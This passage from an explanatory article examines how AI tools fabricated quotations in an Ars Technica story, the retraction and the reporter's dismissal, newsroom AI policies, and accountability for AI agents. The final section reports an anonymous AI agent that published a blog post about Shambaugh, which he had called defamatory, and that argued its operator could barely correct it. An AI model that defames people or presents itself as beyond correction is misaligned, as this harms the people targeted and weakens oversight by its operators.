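- When ChatGPT answered, he could have compared its wording with the text he had just pasted in.
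- When he moved the quotations from his notes to the draft, he could have searched for each one in the post. He admits that he failed to verify them at this stage.
- Orland could have checked the quotations before publication. Edwards says that Orland trusted him, but it is unknown whether Orland knew he had used AI tools on the source.
- An editor could have followed the link to the blog. It is unknown who edited the article, how closely they read it, or whether Ars Technica expected its editors to check quotations at all.
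- Someone could have asked Shambaugh to confirm his words. This might not have worked in time, since 404 Media wrote to him and got no answer, but he did talk to several other reporters.

Edwards's illness helps explain the first three failures, but not why nobody else caught the mistake. The blog post *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* asked whether Ars Technica had any process for confirming that quotations were accurate and in context, and neither Fisher's note nor Edwards's statement answers that. If the site relied entirely on its reporters to check quotations, the only person responsible for checking them that Friday was Edwards, who had a fever and was rushing to finish.

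### Discovery and removal

Shambaugh found the false quotations himself and wrote in the comments under the article that they "do not exist at the source you link". He thought they were AI hallucinations. Hacker News user usefulposter said that some subscribers responded by accusing him of being a bot, though two other Hacker News users took the remark as a joke. Aftermath reported that other readers, including regulars on the site, also began to notice the problem.

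The Internet Archive saved a copy of the comments at 4:17 p.m. Eastern time (21:17 UTC). Ars Technica removed the article at 4:22 p.m., according to the retraction notice in MediaPost. It had been online for an hour and 42 minutes. The comments disappeared with it, so Shambaugh's complaint survives only in the archived copy and in other people's quotations.

Edwards says that when he realized what had happened, he asked his boss to pull the article because he was too ill to fix it that day. He does not say whether Shambaugh's comment alerted him. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reproduces the message Edwards posted with his statement. In that message, he explained that management had told him not to comment until it did.

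A long-time Ars Technica staff member also indicated that the story was removed on Friday. In a forum message, which Melhuish copied into the comments on Shambaugh's blog, the staff member wrote that "we have pulled the story" and that an explanation would probably have to wait until Monday because it was Friday afternoon. Fisher's note came sooner, shortly before Edwards posted his statement on Sunday.

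## The retraction, the dismissal and the published AI rules

### The notice and the editor's note

Ars Technica gave its first explanation in a forum message on Friday, in which a staff member wrote that the story "may have gone against our content policies" and that the site was investigating. The message survives in the comments on Shambaugh's blog.

Ars Technica then published a short retraction notice, which MediaPost reproduced. In it, Ars Technica said it had found "following additional review" that the story "did not meet our standards". The notice gave the headline and the times of publication and removal but no reason, and did not mention quotations or AI. MediaPost dates it to Friday, which may be too early, because the staff member was still writing about concerns rather than a finding that day, and on Sunday 404 Media found only an error page at the article's address.

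Ken Fisher's editor's note of Sunday 15 February was much more explicit. He admitted that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and attributed to someone who had not said them, and called this "a serious failure of our standards". He wrote that it was especially distressing at Ars Technica because the site had for years covered the risks of relying on AI and had a written policy that reflected them. He apologized to readers and wrote that the site had also apologized to Shambaugh.

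Fisher also reported that the site had reviewed recent work and found no other problems, so this appeared to be "an isolated incident". He did not say how many articles the review covered, who had written them, or whether anyone had checked their quotations against the sources. The site had had two days, over a weekend, to do the review. His wording was suitably cautious ("at this time", "appears"), and the review continued for another 12 days, but Ars Technica announced no further findings when it ended.

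The rule Fisher cited bars Ars Technica from publishing AI-generated material unless it is clearly labeled and presented for demonstration. Invented quotations printed as a person's own words break that rule. But the rule covers only what appears on the site, not how a reporter gathers material. If the Claude-based tool had copied Shambaugh's sentences correctly, the article would have contained nothing AI-generated, and Edwards would have complied with the rule as Fisher quoted it.

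### The objections to deleting the article

Aftermath objected that news sites generally correct and update inaccurate stories instead of deleting them. Shambaugh had first asked for a correction and an explanation, and Fisher's note gave the explanation. The day after the note appeared, Shambaugh wrote that he had asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and state the specific reason for the retraction. He feared that people would otherwise take "did not meet our standards" to mean that the story about the agent was false. He said this had already happened but gave no examples.

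Ars Technica does not seem to have publicly answered this request. Edwards's illness was a good reason to remove the article on a Friday afternoon, but it does not explain why no colleague restored a marked version the following week. A better argument for deletion is that false quotations can spread even from a page with a warning, since a search engine or chatbot may repeat them without the warning. The site could have addressed this by cutting the quotations and listing them in a note.

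Deleting the text also did little to hide the errors, because the Internet Archive had a copy and Shambaugh linked to it. The deletion mainly affected people who followed an old link to the article and did not know about Fisher's note. Shambaugh's request therefore seems reasonable, and one more sentence in the retraction notice would have met half of it.

### The date of Edwards's dismissal

On 27 February Aurich Lawson, the site's creative director, closed the comments under the editor's note. In a message quoted in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), he wrote that the review was complete and "the appropriate internal steps have been taken". He promised readers a guide to how the site used AI and said the site did not comment on personnel decisions.

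By the next day, Edwards's biography on the site was in the past tense, according to an archived copy that Harrison Dupré found. In her report for Futurism, which broke the news, she wrote that Ars Technica had fired him. Neither the site nor Condé Nast replied to her questions, and Edwards told her he could not comment. Roush (2026) summarized the report on 3 March in *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*.

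Nobody has published the exact date of Edwards's dismissal. It probably happened between 15 February, when Edwards still referred to "my boss" and "management", and 28 February. Accounts that place it in March use the date it was reported.

### One reporter or the editing process?

Fisher named no member of staff in his note, and MediaPost praised the response as honorable and observed that he had blamed nobody. Aftermath read the note as blaming the two authors, because Fisher cited a clear rule and wrote that it "was not followed here". Both readings fit the text, since Fisher named nobody but only the people who wrote the article could have broken the rule in the way he described.

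Kyle Orland, the story's second author, whom Edwards had cleared of blame, shared the note and wrote that he had always followed the rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published", according to 404 Media. His wording shows that he could not vouch for quotations published under his own name.

Some readers thought the dismissal was the only proper response to invented quotations. Others also blamed the editors. Ian Kennedy, commenting on MediaPost's article, said the editors' failure to catch the quotations before publication was a serious issue. Another reader wrote to Ars Technica about the working conditions of a reporter who was ill, and argued that more senior staff should bear more responsibility. A third doubted that a site with free articles could afford to employ people to check quotations.

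Cost constrains a small newsroom, but it is a less persuasive argument here because all the quotations in question came from one short web page. Edwards made the decisive mistake, and his illness only partly excuses him because checking quotations is a basic part of a reporter's job. Fisher's silence about the site's own checks is harder to excuse.

Other editors have given readers a fuller account of similar failures than Ars Technica did. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, records that Wired, which Condé Nast also owns, published an apparently AI-fabricated story by a fake freelancer in 2025. Wired admitted that the story had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit from a senior editor. When the Australian site Crikey removed articles by a contributor who had used ChatGPT, its editor-in-chief acknowledged that nobody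 had sent the contributor its guidelines and that the site needed better ways to catch problems before publication.

### The policy of 22 April

Ars Technica published the promised guide on 22 April 2026, just under eight weeks after Lawson's message. The clause most important to this case, as Tobitt quotes it, requires material attributed to a named source to come from "direct engagement" with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents that the reporter has reviewed. Staff may not use AI to generate, extract or summarize anything they then attribute to a named person, whether as a direct quotation, a paraphrase or a description of the person's views.

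A second clause lets reporters do research with AI tools that the site has "vetted and approved". Its examples are navigating large amounts of material, summarizing background documents and searching datasets. Reporters may not treat the output as an authoritative source and must verify all of it. The policy also covers disclosure, so that editors know when staff have used AI.

The clause on images is looser and lets the creative team use AI in producing "certain visual material" if people control the creative direction and editorial judgment. One reader complained that this rules out almost nothing, since a person nearly always writes the prompt and chooses the result. Lawson said in the comments that his team made little use of such tools, but his comment is not part of the rule.

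Finally, under the rules, anyone who uses AI in editorial work is responsible for the accuracy of the result and cannot transfer that responsibility to colleagues or editors. Some readers took this as a reference to Edwards. The rule is sensible for the person using the tool because it stops a reporter from handing over unchecked AI output and hoping an editor will find the mistakes. But others can still have a duty to check when one person is fully responsible, and readers who already thought the editors had escaped blame saw the clause as a way for them to avoid it again.

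Ars Technica said these standards already applied before it published them. It may well have had some of them in an internal document, since Fisher mentioned a written policy in February. But the rule he quoted then covered only published material, and Tobitt describes the guidelines as "since updated". Edwards's statement also makes it doubtful that he knew of a ban on extracting quotations with AI. He openly described trying to do so, and offered in mitigation that he had not used the tool to write the article. Either he did not know the rule, or the site wrote it after his mistake. The site could show whether the rule existed in February by publishing that version of its internal policy.

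### The February workflow under the April policy

Applying the April policy to what Edwards says he did shows where it would have made a difference:

| What Edwards did | Under the April policy |
|---|---|
| Asked an experimental Claude-based tool to extract passages from Shambaugh's post | Forbidden if he meant to attribute them to Shambaugh, even if the tool copied them perfectly |
| Pasted the post into ChatGPT to ask why the tool had refused | Allowed only if ChatGPT was an approved tool for this purpose |
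| Put ChatGPT's wording in his notes as quotations | Forbidden |
| Moved the quotations into the draft without checking them | Forbidden, because he had to verify everything |
| Submitted the article | He would have had to disclose his use of AI, but no clause requires a second person to check the quotations |

The first row shows the main change. Edwards broke the February rule only when the false quotations were published, whereas the April policy would have barred him from using even the first tool. The ban also means that reporters don't have to judge how reliable a tool is, which someone working on deadline with a fever is likely to get wrong.

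Every row still depends on the reporter. A reporter who is too ill or rushed to check quotations may also forget to disclose that he used AI, and an editor who doesn't know has no particular reason to open the source. The policy would work better if it required someone other than the reporter to search the source for every quotation when AI was used on the notes.

Readers objected mainly to reporters still being allowed to use AI to summarize background documents. One compared this to giving every employee a flamethrower and then holding them responsible for the fires. He argued that a check thorough enough to catch every error takes longer than reading the document, so a reporter who saves time must be skipping part of the check. Others replied that AI is useful for finding the few relevant pages in a huge collection, and the reporter can then read those pages.

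The critic is right about short documents, because a reporter has to read a two-page post to find out whether a summary of it left out something important. But nobody can read all of a 50,000-page release, so a search that finds 20 relevant pages is useful even if it misses others. The policy permits both summarizing and searching.

It also leaves an awkward boundary between background and attribution. A reporter who has read an AI summary of a background document may later write that its author "argues" something. That would break the first clause, even though the second permits the summary. By Edwards's account, something similar happened in February, when text he had obtained for one purpose ended up in his notes as quotations.

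### Stricter rules and other invented quotes

The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the student newspaper updated on 20 July, is much stricter about writing. Its staff may not draft or edit with AI, including the grammar checker Grammarly. The newspaper treats undisclosed AI text in a draft as plagiarism. It also prohibits AI in photographs, graphics, cartoons and crossword clues. Every member must sign the policy when they join.

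In reporting, though, the student paper allows AI as a search engine and for "scraping documents or spreadsheets", as long as reporters verify what they get. Its policy does not specifically forbid using AI to extract quotations. Edwards could have argued that his first tool was scraping a document, so Ars Technica's April policy is stricter on this one point. The student paper states that several rounds of human editors review all published work, but it does not assign any of them to check quotations.

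The New York Times made a very similar mistake in April 2026. It quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats" who should resign that night and stand for election again. According to Tobitt, an AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The corrected article quotes a speech in which Poilievre instead proposed letting constituents petition to remove such members.

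The New York Times ran the false quotation on 14 April, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, and corrected it on 1 May. It kept the article online, replaced the quotation with a real one, and added a note explaining that AI had produced the original and that the reporter should have checked it. This is close to what Shambaugh wanted from Ars Technica, although it took 17 days instead of under two hours. The Times later sent all its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, according to Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers*. The reporter in this case was the Times's Canada bureau chief, so freelancers were an odd audience if the aim was to prevent a repeat.

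The Danish newspaper Berlingske took a middle course in May, when Tobitt reports that it suspended a journalist, removed a seven-paragraph section and corrected two other quotations. The journalist had used an AI tool to summarize expert quotations from an earlier article, but the tool did not have the article and made up the results. Shambaugh had first suspected this kind of failure at Ars Technica. Berlingske's editor-in-chief said that the paper requires journalists to process whatever an AI tool produces, and that this had not happened.

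Both papers fixed the affected passages and kept the rest of the article. Ars Technica might have found that harder because several of its quotations were false and its reporter, who knew the material, was ill, but neither problem would have lasted long.

### Can anyone hold the agent to account?

Shambaugh was more forgiving of Ars Technica than many of its readers were. He described the affair as an example of trust and reputation working as they should. Ars Technica admitted the fabricated quotations because it knew they would damage its credibility, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom to be unhappy with. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, was "untraceable, unaccountable", and its operator could edit or duplicate it at will. Shambaugh concluded that society had no way to correct such an agent's behavior.

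The responses to the two failures largely support him. Within about two weeks, Ars Technica had withdrawn the article, apologized and parted with the reporter. It later published rules that forbid what the reporter did. The agent's operator let it run for six more days and never disclosed their own name.

But having a name and a reputation at stake does not guarantee that a writer will admit mistakes. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the newspaper group Mediahuis Ireland, published quotations invented by AI in his blog about journalism. He admitted that he had noticed the problem in two posts in late 2025 and had not corrected them. A journalist at NRC, a Dutch newspaper that Vandermeersch had once edited, then found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts, and Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from his fellowship. Columbia Journalism Review published an account by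 one of the people he had misquoted. Vandermeersch had more reputation to lose than most reporters, which gave him reason to be careful but also to keep quiet. His name mattered once someone else had checked the posts, because there was then a person to confront and an employer who could act.

The agent could also be corrected to some extent, since it apologized within a day. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quoted, the agent argued that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. This is wrong, since an operator can also switch an agent off, as this agent's operator eventually did. But the operator loses almost nothing by doing so, because the same person can start another agent under a new name the next day, and nobody will connect it with the first.

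In a 9 March interview with Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said the operator might be found by subpoenaing GitHub for the email address behind the account, then subpoenaing the email provider, and perhaps following the trail further. The operator is therefore not strictly untraceable, but few people would go to that expense over a blog post. Shambaugh also told Weiss that he did not consider the post libelous, because its untrue parts did not seriously damage him, although he had called it defamatory on his blog. If it was not libelous, he might have had no claim against the operator even with a name and address.

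Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing who owns them and making operators liable for what they do, with platforms required to enforce the rules. Identifying MJ Rathbun as an AI would not have been enough, because it already described itself as one on its website. Shambaugh had no way to link the agent to a responsible person.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, similarly argues that the law can't assign responsibility until it can establish which AI did what. AI Frontiers proposes an ID system that would tie an agent's actions to a registered record, so that people it harms have someone to pursue. In the US Senate, a bill introduced in July 2026, S. 5051, would have the federal standards agency NIST identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for an agent's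 unauthorized or mistaken conduct among the questions the bill leaves open. Shambaugh would have needed rules on that liability to hold the operator responsible.

Registration would also be easy to avoid. People run OpenClaw on their own computers, so no company stands between an operator and the agent. An operator who wants to stay hidden can open an ordinary account and let the agent pass as a human, and a platform such as GitHub would have to notice that the account was run by an agent. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky because MJ Rathbun had identified itself as an agent and did not write like a person. He expected writing style to become a much less useful clue.
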